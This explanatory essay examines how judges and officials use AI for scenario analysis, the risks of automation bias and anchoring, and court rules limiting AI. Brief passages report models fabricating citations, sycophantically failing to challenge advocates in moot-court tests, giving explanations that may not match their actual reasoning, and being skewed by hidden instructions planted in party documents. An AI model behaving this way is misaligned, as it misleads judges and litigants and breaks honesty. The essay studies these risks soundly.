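# AI scenario analysis in judicial and executive decisions: benefits and the risk of automation bias

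## How judges and officials use hypothetical scenarios, and what AI adds

Scenario analysis means working out what would follow if the facts, the rule or the chosen action were different. Judges and executive officials do it constantly, because a judgment guides later courts and a policy takes effect in an uncertain future. In the past few years both groups have gained access to language models, the AI systems trained on large amounts of text that run chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model can produce a dozen scenarios in seconds and then analyse each one. Lawyers, judges and researchers disagree about whether decision-makers should want that help, and one of their main worries is that people will accept the output too easily.

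The most familiar scenario in a courtroom is the hypothetical, an invented case that usually differs from the real one in one or two facts. Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park, and the police fine someone for riding an electric scooter there. The judge might ask whether the ban would also cover a wheelchair, a child's pedal car or an ambulance on its way to a patient. If the prosecution's reading of "vehicle" includes the ambulance, it is probably too broad, or the rule needs an exception that somebody has to justify.

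Courts use hypotheticals differently when deciding causation, where they often ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. For example, a doctor sends home a patient who has swallowed poison, and the patient dies. If the poison would have killed the patient even with prompt treatment, the doctor was careless but did not cause the death. The judge has to work out what would have happened, which depends more on facts, such as how fast the poison acts, than on the meaning of a rule.

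Judges also consider how a ruling would affect later cases. A court deciding whether a tenant may withhold rent over a broken lift has to consider whether the same reasoning would let another tenant withhold rent over a dripping tap.

Executive officials compare courses of action under uncertainty. A governor with a flood forecast can evacuate a town tonight or wait for the morning's river readings. Evacuating wastes money if the river stays within its banks, and people may die if the governor waits and it floods, so the governor has to consider how each choice would turn out in either case. The governor will later learn whether the forecast was right, but not what would have happened under the other choice. The judge who asks whether an ambulance counts as a "vehicle" gets no such feedback. An AI model's flood forecasts are therefore much easier to check than its interpretations of the word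 "vehicle".

### What AI can supply

AI can contribute to this kind of thinking in four ways. The most limited is to supply questions and hypotheticals, such as "would your reading also cover an ambulance?" Judge Xavier Rodriguez of the federal court for the Western District of Texas uses AI to draft questions for hearings, according to the R Street Institute, a US think tank.

AI can also predict outcomes, such as the chance that an appeal will succeed. Many predictions come from older statistical tools, such as risk assessment instruments, which score how likely a defendant is to miss court or offend again and usually involve no language model. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of courts in Brazil, China and the United States, calls such systems predictive AI because they find patterns in past cases and project them forward. Generative AI, which includes language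 models, composes new text.

The third form is a recommended answer, such as rejecting the appeal or evacuating tonight. The fourth is a finished draft of a judgment or policy paper, with the reasoning written out. All four are decision aids, meaning tools that inform a decision a human still makes.

Questions, predictions, recommendations and drafts invite different amounts of reliance. A judge who reads a question still has to decide about the ambulance, and can dismiss a silly question in a moment. A prediction, recommendation or draft supplies an answer that a busy judge can adopt without doing the reasoning, and checking it properly may take nearly as long as starting from scratch. A draft invites the most reliance because it also settles which issues are discussed and which facts are left out.

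*Judging AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Judge Rodriguez in a challenge to a Texas election law, a case with about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of trial transcript. After publishing findings written in the traditional way, Rodriguez asked a document-review tool running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, to draft an opinion on one free-speech claim. Only two or three of the draft's 12 pages were relevant. The parties disagreed about which legal test applied, and the draft correctly used strict scrutiny, the more demanding one, as Rodriguez had. But Rodriguez suspected that it did so only because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs than the defendants, a possible flaw that checking only the conclusion would not have revealed.

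Current models are far stronger, so the irrelevant pages are weak evidence of what a court would get today. A sound conclusion that rests on a bad reason is harder to dismiss as a fault of old software, because readers cannot detect the bad reason from the conclusion alone.

Questions carry some influence too. Ten hypotheticals about scooters and wheelchairs may keep a judge from ever thinking about horses.

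### Over-reliance and how to measure it

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output too much weight and contrary information too little. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice from an automated system, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh 2026), written for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, quotes a version of this distinction meant for policy evaluation, in which errors of omission include failing to seek alternatives.

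That version fits scenario analysis well. A judge would commit the first error by adopting a model's mistaken claim that a ruling will swamp the courts with new lawsuits, and the second by never considering a scenario that the model left out. The second is probably harder to catch, since the judgment won't mention a scenario that nobody thought of.

Anchoring is the influence of a first number, draft or framing on later judgment, whatever its source. A prosecutor's sentencing demand can anchor a judge, and so can a clerk's memo. Rodriguez uses "anchored" and automation bias more or less interchangeably, and with AI drafts the two will often occur together. The distinction still matters because they may need different remedies. A warning about a tool's error rate might help a judge who trusts the tool too much, but it might do little for a judge already anchored by the tool's draft, who would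 have done better to form a view before reading it.

Courts and ministries should want appropriate reliance, which means accepting a tool's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An official who ignores good advice out of suspicion also fails this standard.

Testing whether an AI tool helps requires measuring the accuracy of the human alone, the AI alone, and the human using the AI. An invented example shows why all three are needed. Suppose a judge alone decides 70 of 100 cases correctly, a tool alone decides 80 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both would be right in 56 cases, both wrong in 6, and only one right in the other 38. A judge who always sided with the correct answer in those 38 would get 94 cases right overall, while one who always sided with the wrong answer would get 56, fewer than the judge or the tool alone. A judge who always copied the tool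 would get 80, which is better than the judge alone but makes the judge's involvement pointless.

So a study in which AI outscores judges does not tell a court how its judges will do once they have the AI. And a study in which judges improve with AI does not show that the judges are adding anything. (The arithmetic also assumes that somebody knows the right answers. For many legal questions nobody does, and researchers have to settle for a substitute, such as agreement with a panel of experts.)

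### How courts and ministries use AI now

The most detailed figures on judges come from the United States. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a stratified random sample of 502 federal judges, from a population of 1,738, in December 2025, and 112 replied. Just over 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% had never used any of the tools listed. The most widely used were the AI research features in Westlaw, a legal database (38.4%), followed by ChatGPT (28.6%). A 2026 article in Lawfare may help explain why Westlaw ranked ahead of ChatGPT. It describes three unsatisfactory choices for US judges: abstain from the most advanced models, try them through personal accounts on consumer terms, or rely on whatever AI comes with their research platform.

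Training has not kept up. Only 38.9% of the judges said court administrators had offered them any. Of those, 73.8% attended, so fewer than three in ten respondents had received training from their own courts.

Of the judges, 30.0% used AI for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents. Only 4.5% (five judges) used it to inform decisions, and 1.8% (two judges) to make them. Jaitley and colleagues combined those two answers with "prepare questions for a proceeding" in a category called decision making, which came to 10.9%. The category therefore groups judges who want questions for a hearing with judges who want a ruling, though they rely on AI in very different ways.

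These numbers have other limitations. Judges with strong feelings about AI, in either direction, may have been more likely to reply. Fifteen respondents said they don't use AI in their work after reporting elsewhere in the survey that they did, at least rarely. Only six appellate judges answered, and appellate judges are best known for putting hypotheticals to lawyers during oral argument, so the survey has little data on the judges who probably use scenario analysis most.

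Sabra's *AI in Global Majority Judicial Systems* cites an international UNESCO survey in which 44% of judges had used AI tools for work. Brainstorming, perhaps the closest of their reported uses to scenario analysis, stood at 14%. Only 9% said their organisations had issued guidelines or provided training.

Daniel Ho, who directs Stanford's RegLab, and Helena Lyng-Olsen, a former research fellow there, have catalogued how courts use AI. According to Feiner (2026), in *All rise for JudgeGPT*, the uses they consider lower-risk include organising a case timeline and searching text and video exhibits. The higher-risk uses include translation, transcription, predicting case outcomes, and asking a language model for legal analysis. In 2025, at least two federal judges had to admit that their orders contained facts AI had made up.

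Some courts are now buying tools for legal analysis. In Riverside County, California, court attorneys are testing an "AI clerk" called Learned Hand, mainly to draft research memos that help judges reach decisions, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). Los Angeles County has a contract for the tool worth roughly $314,000 and plans to test it in criminal, family and probate divisions. The company says it tests for bias and accuracy but had published no results by May 2026. Judges in England and Wales have Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) warns that deployment is outpacing independent evidence about its effects on the people the courts serve.

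Brazil and China have gone further. Brazil has one of the highest litigation rates in the world. Ferrari and colleagues attribute its courts' quick adoption of AI to central leadership and digital records. The courts build their own generative systems under rules that sort uses by risk and ban some, such as predicting reoffending from personality traits. Sabra describes Brazilian tools that range from prediction to drafting. Victor identifies which cases meet the Federal Supreme Court's threshold for review. Sócrates reads appeals to the Superior Court of Justice and suggests accepting or rejecting them. SIGMA offers judges templates for reports, decisions and judgments, based on stored texts.

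In China, a national reference system finds similar past cases and helps to draft judgments. In June 2024, the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court added a language model that summarises the facts and disputed issues, generates prompts to guide the judge through the hearing, and writes out reasons once the judge has reached a preliminary decision. Because the judge decides first, the draft should be less likely to anchor the result. But the system then justifies a conclusion already reached, so it is less likely to expose a weak one.

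Governments also differ on whether anyone should predict what judges will do. In 2019, France banned analytics that forecast individual judges' behaviour, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. By contrast, the high court of Jiangxi province in China uses a platform that compares judges' activities with those of their peers, according to *AI in courts and tribunals*, a review by Australia's Victorian Law Reform Commission. Sabra knew of no court in the Global Majority (broadly Africa, Asia and Latin America) where AI issues final decisions by itself.

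Evidence about ministers and civil servants is patchier, because governments seldom release officials' prompts. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often uses chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot loose ideas, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, reflects, and repeats the process, usually four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom of information request for his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his capacity as minister. Marsh finds it hard to see how such use could fall outside the job, which seems right because thinking about policy is a large part of a minister's work.

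The British government built a chatbot for civil servants called Redbox, which did research and summarised documents. In the summer of 2025 it had over 6,000 users sending 30,000 messages a week. By October the government was winding it down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot had become freely available to many departments. *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. The seven prompts were fairly simple. One asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, and another asked for advice on podcasts to appear on. The government rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious".

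Marsh also raises the possibility that the Trump administration turned a chatbot's recommendation directly into policy. The tariffs it announced in April 2025 matched a formula that several chatbots gave when people asked how to solve trade deficits, but Marsh concedes that nobody can prove the administration got the formula from a chatbot.

Very little of this activity is scenario analysis proper. Jaitley and colleagues gave judges a list of uses that ranged from transcription to making decisions, but it did not include testing a rule against invented facts or comparing the consequences of different rulings. Ferrari and colleagues mention "exploring legal scenarios" as something generative AI can help with, and Sabra treats simulating legal scenarios as a possible future use of AI. The closest real examples are Rodriguez's hearing questions, the Shenzhen court's prompts and Wildberger's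 rounds of ideas.

Most evidence on benefit and harm comes from related tools, mainly risk assessment instruments, research assistants and drafting aids. How well those results apply to scenario analysis depends a good deal on what the tool gives the user. An experiment in which judges read a risk score is much better evidence of how judges use predicted outcomes than of how they use a list of questions they still have to answer.

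## The case for AI that questions a judge's reasoning

The case for AI in judging is strongest when the AI only asks questions, which is the most limited help it can give. A good question can expose an assumption the judge did not know they were making. Clerks, colleagues and lawyers already ask such questions, but not consistently, and a trial judge usually decides alone.

### Checkpoints before the ruling

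*Invisible Judgments* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026), an essay by a US magistrate judge in Colorado, argues for software that systematically questions a judge's reasoning. Long before ruling on a motion, a judge has chosen which filing to read first, how to order the events, which facts deserve attention and which precedent is closest. The essay calls these choices micro-judgments. None of them settles the case, but each makes some conclusions easier to reach and others harder to see. Clerks make many of them too, and a judge who accepts a clerk's memo also accepts most of the clerk's choices about framing, chronology and authorities without examining them one by one.

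Dominguez Braswell thinks most current AI tools make this worse because they run through all of those steps in seconds and present a polished answer. The essay describes this as far more dangerous than hallucinations, the invented facts and citations that get most of the attention. That seems plausible, because a slanted framing can't be looked up the way a suspicious citation can.

Suppose a tenant has withheld rent over a broken lift. In their briefs, the landlord frames the issue as whether tenants may stop paying whenever something breaks, while the tenant frames it as whether a landlord may charge for a service it no longer provides. Dominguez Braswell's system would prompt the judge to state the issue before it offered anything, then show the judge's wording beside both briefs. If the judge's version matches the landlord's almost word for word, the judge can consider whether that framing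 is right or just the first one they read.

After the judge first reviews the case, the system would record which way the judge leaned and show the judge that note later. It would flag facts the judge seems to be assuming, such as that the tenant can manage the stairs, and show whether the record supports them. Another checkpoint would look for patterns in the judge's earlier decisions, such as inconsistent reasoning in similar cases. Dominguez Braswell already tries to get some of this from existing tools through standing instructions and careful prompts, but reports that it works imperfectly and inconsistently.

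Dominguez Braswell concedes several risks. A system that points out gaps could lead the judge outside the record and the parties' arguments, so Dominguez Braswell would have it work from material such as the parties' submissions. The system would also store the judge's first instincts, and nobody should mine this record of private deliberations or use it for profiling. Because the system's reflections would be imperfect judgments too, it should phrase them as questions. A badly designed checkpoint could reinforce a first instinct or give the judge false confidence that a bias had been dealt with. It could also slow the work down, and Dominguez Braswell wants each checkpoint to take seconds.

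Some of these safeguards have drawbacks. A busy judge can click past a prompt that takes only seconds. A system limited to the parties' submissions could not generate a question about an ambulance that neither side had mentioned. It would probably be better to restrict the system's claims about the facts but let it use hypothetical cases freely, as appellate judges do, as long as it labels them as hypothetical.

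The Thomson Reuters Institute published the essay. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw and sells AI tools to lawyers and courts, so it stands to gain if judges decide they need better software. But the essay is hardly an advertisement, since it criticises how today's tools work and predicts that vendors will find checkpoints unattractive to build.

### Anchoring and framing in judges

The argument depends on judges being swayed by things they do not notice, and experiments support that fairly well. *Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five common errors of judgment and found all five. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) describes the anchoring test. The judges set damages for a plaintiff badly injured by a delivery truck, in a case where the defendant admitted liability. Half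 of the judges first ruled on a frivolous motion to dismiss the case for falling short of $75,000, the minimum for that kind of claim in federal court. Nearly all of them denied it, but this group's awards averaged $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among judges who never saw the motion.

The 2015 paper adds experiments with more than 600 trial judges in three countries, some of them using much subtler anchors. In one, 71 judges sentenced a man for manslaughter in years and 60 sentenced the same man in months. The averages were 9.7 years and 5.5 years. In another, military judges gave 8.52 years for manslaughter when they sentenced it before an unrelated, lesser crime, and 6.65 years when they sentenced it afterwards. (Arizona and Dutch judges showed no clear difference on the manslaughter, but the order did affect their sentences for the lesser crime.)

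Researchers in Germany went further and used numbers that participants knew were random. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reviews two of these experiments. In the first, judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation and were told the number was randomly generated. Those who saw nine months gave longer sentences.

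In the second experiment, junior lawyers rather than judges set the demand themselves by rolling dice, which the researchers had loaded to give three or nine. About 79% of them said the number was irrelevant to their decision, but the group with the higher roll gave longer sentences.

Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, object that many such designs are artificial. Participants often had to say whether the anchor was too high or too low before they passed sentence, which no real court requires, and there is evidence that the effect can disappear without that step. Imhoff and Nickolaus left it out and gave 475 German law students a detailed manslaughter file with sentencing demands from both sides. Both demands influenced the sentences, and their order made no difference.

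A judge who follows a prosecutor's demand isn't always making a mistake, because the figure may reflect how serious the case is, which a dice roll can't. *The debiasing paradox*, a 2026 paper on Chinese and American courts, cites a meta-analysis (a pooled statistical analysis) of 45 legal experiments in which relevant anchors had larger effects than irrelevant ones. A party's brief and an AI draft are both relevant anchors, so they may influence real cases more than the dice results suggest, but some of that influence will be justified.

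There is also evidence that framing affects judges' decisions. *Gains, Losses, and Judges* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2018) describes a study of 38 administrative law judges in New York City. Half of them assessed a rent system that added $50 for paying by credit card, and 47% called it unfair. Only 5% of the other half called the system unfair when it was described as taking $50 off for paying in cash. The groups were small, and the judges were asked about fairness, not law.

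In an older study, judges advised one side on whether to settle a copyright case. For either side, the offer was $10,000 better than the expected result of a trial, but judges were more willing to recommend it to the plaintiff, who would gain money, than to the defendant, who would lose some. Rachlinski and Wistrich later ran eight experiments on legal cases with a total of 1,186 judges at conferences, and again found that judges treated losses and gains very differently. Guthrie and colleagues had found that framing influenced judges somewhat less than lay people, but still influenced them.

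The anchoring experiments may not fully carry over to Dominguez Braswell's checkpoints, because they are about numbers, whereas a judge who adopts one side's statement of the issue has absorbed words. The framing experiments are closer, as is some of the work that Engel (2022) surveys in *Judicial Decision-Making*. People faced with messy evidence reason back and forth between the evidence and a provisional conclusion until the two fit, and they can become partisan while believing that they are impartial. If judges do this too, a record of their initial leaning would be useful, because by the end the evidence will seem to have pointed that way all along.

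These experiments provide much stronger evidence of the problem than of the remedy. Rachlinski and colleagues tested one remedy on judges at a conference in Ohio. The judges set damages for a plaintiff who had lost an arm. Some read that the plaintiff had mentioned an award on a television show, of either $150,000 or $10 million. Half the judges also read a short reminder of three awards that had survived appeal, to give them a sense of scale.

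| Award mentioned by the plaintiff | Median damages without the reminder | Median damages with the reminder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $150,000 | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| No figure | $750,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $10 million | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

With the reminder, the high anchor no longer moved the median. The low anchor still cut it by $250,000, and the reminder unintentionally raised awards. Rachlinski and colleagues call the result partly successful at best. They also report that warning people about anchors does little, and that asking judges to explain their awards did not reduce the effect of an irrelevant anchor. These findings are discouraging for any checkpoint that only asks the judge to reflect. But a checkpoint could be far more specific than a warning and show the judge exactly what to reconsider, with a message such as "Your statement of the issue copies the landlord's brief."

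Recording a first instinct could reduce anchoring or add to it. Judge Mark Bennett has suggested that judges settle on a tentative sentence before consulting sentencing guidelines, so that the guidelines are less likely to anchor them. But Imhoff and Nickolaus note that people's wish to be consistent with their own earlier answers may be enough to explain some anchoring results. A judge who records a first instinct may therefore end up defending it.

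### Generating hypotheticals by computer

Dominguez Braswell's checkpoints examine how a judge is handling the case at hand, while hypotheticals test the rule. Researchers were using computers to generate hypotheticals decades before modern language models. In the 1980s, Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley of the University of Massachusetts built HYPO, a program that generated arguments about trade secrets. They described past cases along dimensions, which are features that help one side to varying degrees. One dimension was the number of outsiders a company had told about its secret, and the company's claim grew weaker as that number rose.

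Suppose a company told five outsiders a trade secret and is suing a rival for stealing it. Suppose also that in one precedent a company that told three people won, and in another a company that told 400 lost. A program like HYPO can raise the number of outsiders from five to 50, then to 300, keeping the other facts fixed, until the case matches the losing precedent better. The company's lawyer then has to say how many disclosures are too many, and why. The program can also change another fact, for example by supposing that all 300 outsiders had promised to keep the secret, to test whether that would save the claim. HYPO set out the arguments each side could make and the precedents supporting them, but it did not decide cases.

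HYPO's major limitation was that people had to code every case by hand, and the program could vary only what they had coded. A language model accepts ordinary prose about any area of law. But HYPO's users always knew which fact had changed, while a language model may change several at once, so the judge can't tell which one altered the answer.

### Working through the park rule

The ban on vehicles in a park comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who used it in 1958 to argue that legal words have a clear core and an uncertain edge. Lon Fuller replied with the case of a working army truck that local people want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The rule is a convenient test of what an AI tool that questions a judge's reasoning could do.

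Suppose the judge is inclined to uphold the fine on the electric scooter, and the system asks for a definition of "vehicle". The judge answers that it is any motorised machine built to carry people or goods. The system then generates variants of the case and records the judge's answer to each before showing what the definition implies.

| Case | Result under the definition | Judge's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
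| Electric scooter | Banned | Banned |
| Ambulance on its way to a patient | Banned | Allowed |
| The same ambulance, with the crew going to lunch | Banned | Banned |
| Battery-powered toy car with a child in it | Banned | Allowed |
| Army truck on a plinth as a war memorial | Banned | Allowed |

The ambulance driven to lunch is a control. The first ambulance differs from the scooter in both size and purpose, so we could not tell from the judge's answer about it alone which difference mattered. The second ambulance differs from the first only in purpose, and the judge's answer changes.

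In three of the five cases, the judge's answer contradicts the judge's own definition. The rule needs an emergency exception to allow the ambulance. The judge's answer about the truck suggests that the ban is about driving rather than what stands in the park. Asked about the toy car, the judge says that something moving at walking pace endangers no one. The revised rule bans driving or riding a motorised machine in the park faster than walking pace, except in an emergency.

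The system runs the cases again. If the crew drives to lunch at normal speed, the rule now gives the same result as the judge in every case except possibly the scooter, where the result depends on how fast the rider was going. The question about a toy car has shown that the judge was ready to uphold the fine in the real case without knowing the rider's speed, which the record may not contain.

The new rule may need revising too, because a delivery lorry moving at walking pace satisfies it, and the judge will probably want to ban the lorry. The rule is also hard to justify legally, since the judge is interpreting the town's ban, not writing a new one, and the ban doesn't mention speed. A judge who thinks the wording can't support a distinction based on speed may prefer to change the answer about the toy car, and accept that it breaks a rule nobody will enforce against a child. The software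 can show that two answers conflict, but the judge has to choose which one to give up.

The choice of variants also influences the result. The ambulance, the toy car and the memorial all make the ban look too broad, whereas questions about racing bicycles and horse-drawn carts would have made the judge's definition look too narrow.

### How well language models ask questions

The usefulness of such a tool depends on the quality of its questions. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem et al., 2026) tested whether language models could play US Supreme Court justices in moot courts, the practice hearings lawyers use to prepare. It used 62 cases argued in the first half of 2024. Each model received the facts, the legal question and the argument so far, and had to produce a named justice's next remark. The researchers built eight simulators from five models, some of which could search the case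 files.

The questions often seemed realistic. In paired comparisons, human reviewers preferred the best simulator's remarks 55.6% of the time, counting ties as half, while the justices' real remarks scored 41.1%. Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding that the models outdid the justices, because some real remarks are procedural and dull to read. Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60% of the legal issues in the real arguments, though they had many attempts, with three runs for each of the nine justices. When the researchers required questions to address every part of an issue, the best simulator covered 41% of the issues.

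The simulators' questions were also less varied than the justices'. Under all three classification schemes the researchers tried, the models' questions clustered in one or two categories, such as statutory interpretation, while the justices' remarks were spread more evenly. This could lead a judge to make errors of omission, for instance if none of the questions are about the purpose of the park ban.

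The simulators did worst on tests of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to go along with its user. In one test the advocate abandoned the client's case and began arguing for the other side. In another the advocate made political remarks that the simulated justice would be expected to resist. The simulators objected less than 10% of the time in both. They did better on plain flaws in reasoning. The best ones caught over 80% of cases for seven of ten types of flaw, though all of them struggled with misuse of numbers and samples. Their questions were also more combative than the real ones, so a tool can sound tough and still fail to object when an advocate switches sides.

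Zhang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and today's are much stronger, so the exact scores are probably out of date. Greater capability may not fix the faults, however. One model in the study did far worse with the human reviewers than an older model that it usually beats on standard benchmarks. Another limitation is that the study is about training lawyers. A judge's tool would have to challenge the person using it, which is where sycophancy does the most damage, and models also have their own biases.

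Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Dominguez Braswell reports a trial in which judges decided cases with and without a questioning tool. Zhang and colleagues call testing with real moot court participants an essential next step, and Dominguez Braswell says that developers should validate checkpoints before anyone presumes they work. The Ohio experiment comes closest, since it gave judges a corrective just before they decided, but the corrective was a single paragraph, the same for every judge who received it. A checkpoint would respond to what each judge had written, and the Ohio results cannot show how much difference that would make.

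## The case for keeping AI out of judicial reasoning

Some courts would object to a questioning tool even if an experiment showed that it helped judges reason better, because their main concern is that judges do their own thinking, however well software could do it.

Quebec's courts take this position. On 31 August 2026, the heads of the province's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts signed joint guidelines for judges, *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (Cour supérieure du Québec, 2026). A few months earlier, a newspaper had reported that a Quebec judgment cited cases that did not exist. The guidelines advise judges against using generative AI for legal reasoning, analysing facts, assessing evidence, determining the outcome or drafting their reasons. Judges may cautiously use it to correct or translate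 their own writing (though not draft judgments), find information in a specific document, build a chronology from facts they have already selected, and produce purely descriptive summaries. The signatories present the guidelines as recommendations and advise judges to abstain when in doubt.

An optional checklist at the end advises against using AI for any task that concerns, or might concern, legal reasoning, whether directly or indirectly. That almost certainly rules out asking a model for variants of the park case, since the variants are meant to affect how the judge reads "vehicle". The checklist also advises against prompts meant to assess consistency or steer the judge's reasoning, which fairly describes Dominguez Braswell's checkpoints.

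In June 2026, India's Supreme Court published a looser draft for comment, the *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (Supreme Court of India, 2026). The draft would require AI to remain "strictly subservient" to human judgment, and only judges could determine law and fact. But it would also require courts to actively look for chances to use AI that demonstrably improves access to justice. Bar and Bench's *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations* reports that the draft permits AI-assisted legal research and drafting.

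The draft's central rule, quoted in The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026), forbids judges to let an algorithm "alone" settle a case or to base a ruling "solely" on AI output. Under that wording, a judge who reads a model's analysis, agrees with it and signs the order has arguably complied, whereas a judge in Quebec should not have asked for the analysis. Some of India's High Courts are stricter. The Gujarat High Court bars AI from judicial reasoning, drafting orders and considering bail or sentences, according to ThePrint's *Gujarat HC bars AI use in decision-making, judgment drafting* (2026). The Punjab and Haryana High Court has told judicial officers not to use AI tools even for legal research, as News Arena India reported.

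Some of the arguments behind these rules apply only to today's software, while others would apply even to a tool whose legal analysis was always right, meaning that a panel of excellent judges with unlimited time would agree with it. Such a tool would answer some of the Quebec signatories' objections, such as their claims that generative AI does not understand the law and cannot grasp the human context of a case. If the courts owned the tool, it would also answer the objection that no secure, authorised tool exists. (The Superior Court of Québec has already run a pilot with 22 volunteer judges, described in its *Evaluation Report* (2026).)

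### Deciding in person

The law gives the power to decide a case to a particular person. In April 2026, Judge Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on non-existent authorities. According to The Tribune's *AI’s use in legal decisions poses major risks*, Sheehan ruled that the arbitrator could not delegate the decision to a third party, much less to a language model. This argument applies even to a model that makes no mistakes. A retired judge who secretly decided cases for a sitting judge would also lack the authority to decide them, however accurate the decisions were.

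Reading a list of hypotheticals is hardly delegation, though. It is harder to say whether a judge who reads a model's full analysis, finds it convincing and adopts it has delegated the decision. Judges often adopt lawyers' arguments, and people don't conclude that the lawyer decided the case. But a lawyer has an opponent who attacks the argument, and the judge knows which side the lawyer is on.

A judge also has to give the real reasons for a decision, because the losing party needs them to challenge it on appeal. The Shenzhen court's system is open to this objection because it writes out reasons after the judge has reached a preliminary decision. If the judge ruled against a tenant for seeming evasive, the system could produce a legally flawless text that never mentions this. Better software would not fix the problem and would probably make it harder to notice, since a skilful writer can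 find a respectable justification for any result the law allows.

The best reply is that clerks already frame issues and draft judgments, and the parties never find out what the clerks left out. Supporters of a ban can answer that a clerk works for the court, owes it duties and can explain why a memo omits a precedent. A language model will also give an explanation if asked, but the explanation may not match how the model reached its answer. This difference matters, but it helps the judge more than the parties. Courts that bar AI because hidden framing is wrong in principle should also examine how they use clerks.

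Another argument is that a judge who does not write the reasons may never think the problem through. Suppose a judge, while writing why a broken lift entitles a tenant to withhold rent, notices that the explanation is too broad because it would also cover a dripping tap. A judge given a fluent, finished draft might miss that problem. The objection also applies to clerks' drafts. It is much weaker against a tool that only asks questions, because the judge still does the writing and the questions make careless reasons harder to write.

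This argument mostly fails if the tool is perfect, because a perfect tool would have detected the tap. But even with such a tool, judges who rarely work through a problem themselves may lose the ability over time, and then nobody could tell if the tool stopped being right. The Quebec checklist is meant to prevent this. It includes questions about whether the judge analysed the case before consulting the tool, kept a record of that work, and avoided using generated text as the starting point for the reasons.

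### Analysis the parties never see

A party should be able to answer any point that might decide the case. Suppose a judge privately consults a model and accepts the argument in its output that the park ban must cover electric scooters, because otherwise it could not cover petrol mopeds. The rider's lawyer could have replied that the town bans mopeds under a separate rule, but never hears the argument. It may not appear in the judgment either, so an appeal court might not catch the mistake. The Quebec guidelines advise judges not to use generative AI to obtain outside information or analysis that could influence a decision unless the parties have had a chance to debate it.

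Disclosure is a strong reply. The judge can send the moped question to both sides before the hearing or ask it aloud, as appellate judges do with their own hypotheticals. An AI-generated hypothetical would then get more scrutiny than one that a judge thinks of privately and never raises in court. Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, also thinks courts must be transparent about any use of AI.

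Disclosure would need limits. A model can produce 30 scenarios in a minute, more than a tenant without a lawyer can answer. Handing over the judge's whole conversation with the model would expose deliberations that courts keep secret. A workable rule might require the judge to disclose any AI-generated point they are inclined to rely on, though the parties would have to trust the judge to recognise those points.

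The objection is also stronger for factual scenarios than for legal ones. Judges commonly read up on the law by themselves, and a hypothetical about the meaning of "vehicle" is close to legal research. But a model's conclusion that the poison would have killed the patient within an hour is a factual claim and belongs in evidence, where the other side can question an expert about it.

The right to reply would matter even if the model were always right. Catching mistakes is only part of its purpose. A rider who loses because of a point they never heard has been denied a hearing on it, even if the point was correct. This is a stronger case for disclosure than for a ban.

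### Independence from the supplier

Judges are supposed to be free from outside pressure, including from governments and companies. If judges use a private supplier's model to frame the issues in thousands of cases, the supplier gains influence over the courts without arguing a case. The supplier might also change the model between two hearings of the same dispute without telling anyone. The Quebec signatories write that the opacity of these tools is enough to justify caution. They also warn that documents from the parties may contain hidden instructions that skew a tool's output, so one litigant could influence the analysis the judge reads.

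If many courts use the same model, a trial court and an appeal court are also likely to miss the same things. Human clerks have different blind spots, so a clerk at the appeal court may notice what the trial judge's clerk missed. The moot-court experiments give some reason for concern, because the models' questions fell into far fewer categories than the justices' did.

Courts already depend on private suppliers. Westlaw's search rankings affect which precedents a judge reads, and few people consider that a threat to independence. Courts can also build their own systems, as Brazil's do, or regulate the ones they buy. Under the Indian draft, suppliers would remain accountable for their systems' performance, courts would audit them periodically, and opaque systems would face restrictions in high-risk uses that affect people's liberty or other rights.

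Perfect accuracy would limit the harm a supplier could do, but not eliminate it. Many disputes reach court because the law supports two readings, and a tool could describe both accurately while favouring one by presenting it first or illustrating it with more sympathetic examples. The argument from judicial independence is therefore strongest in contested cases, where judges most want help. Public ownership and audits would address much of this concern, but an audit that only checks for false statements would miss this kind of slant.

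### Being heard by a person

Sumption makes a different argument, that judging can't be reduced to logic and that a judge needs empathy and a moral and emotional response to the people involved. He also predicts that people will less readily accept a decision against them if it seems to come from a machine, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* (2026). Sunita Agarwal, Chief Justice of the Gujarat High Court, similarly says her court's policy aims to protect public trust rather than prohibit AI, according to LiveLaw's *Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making 'Risky'* (2026).

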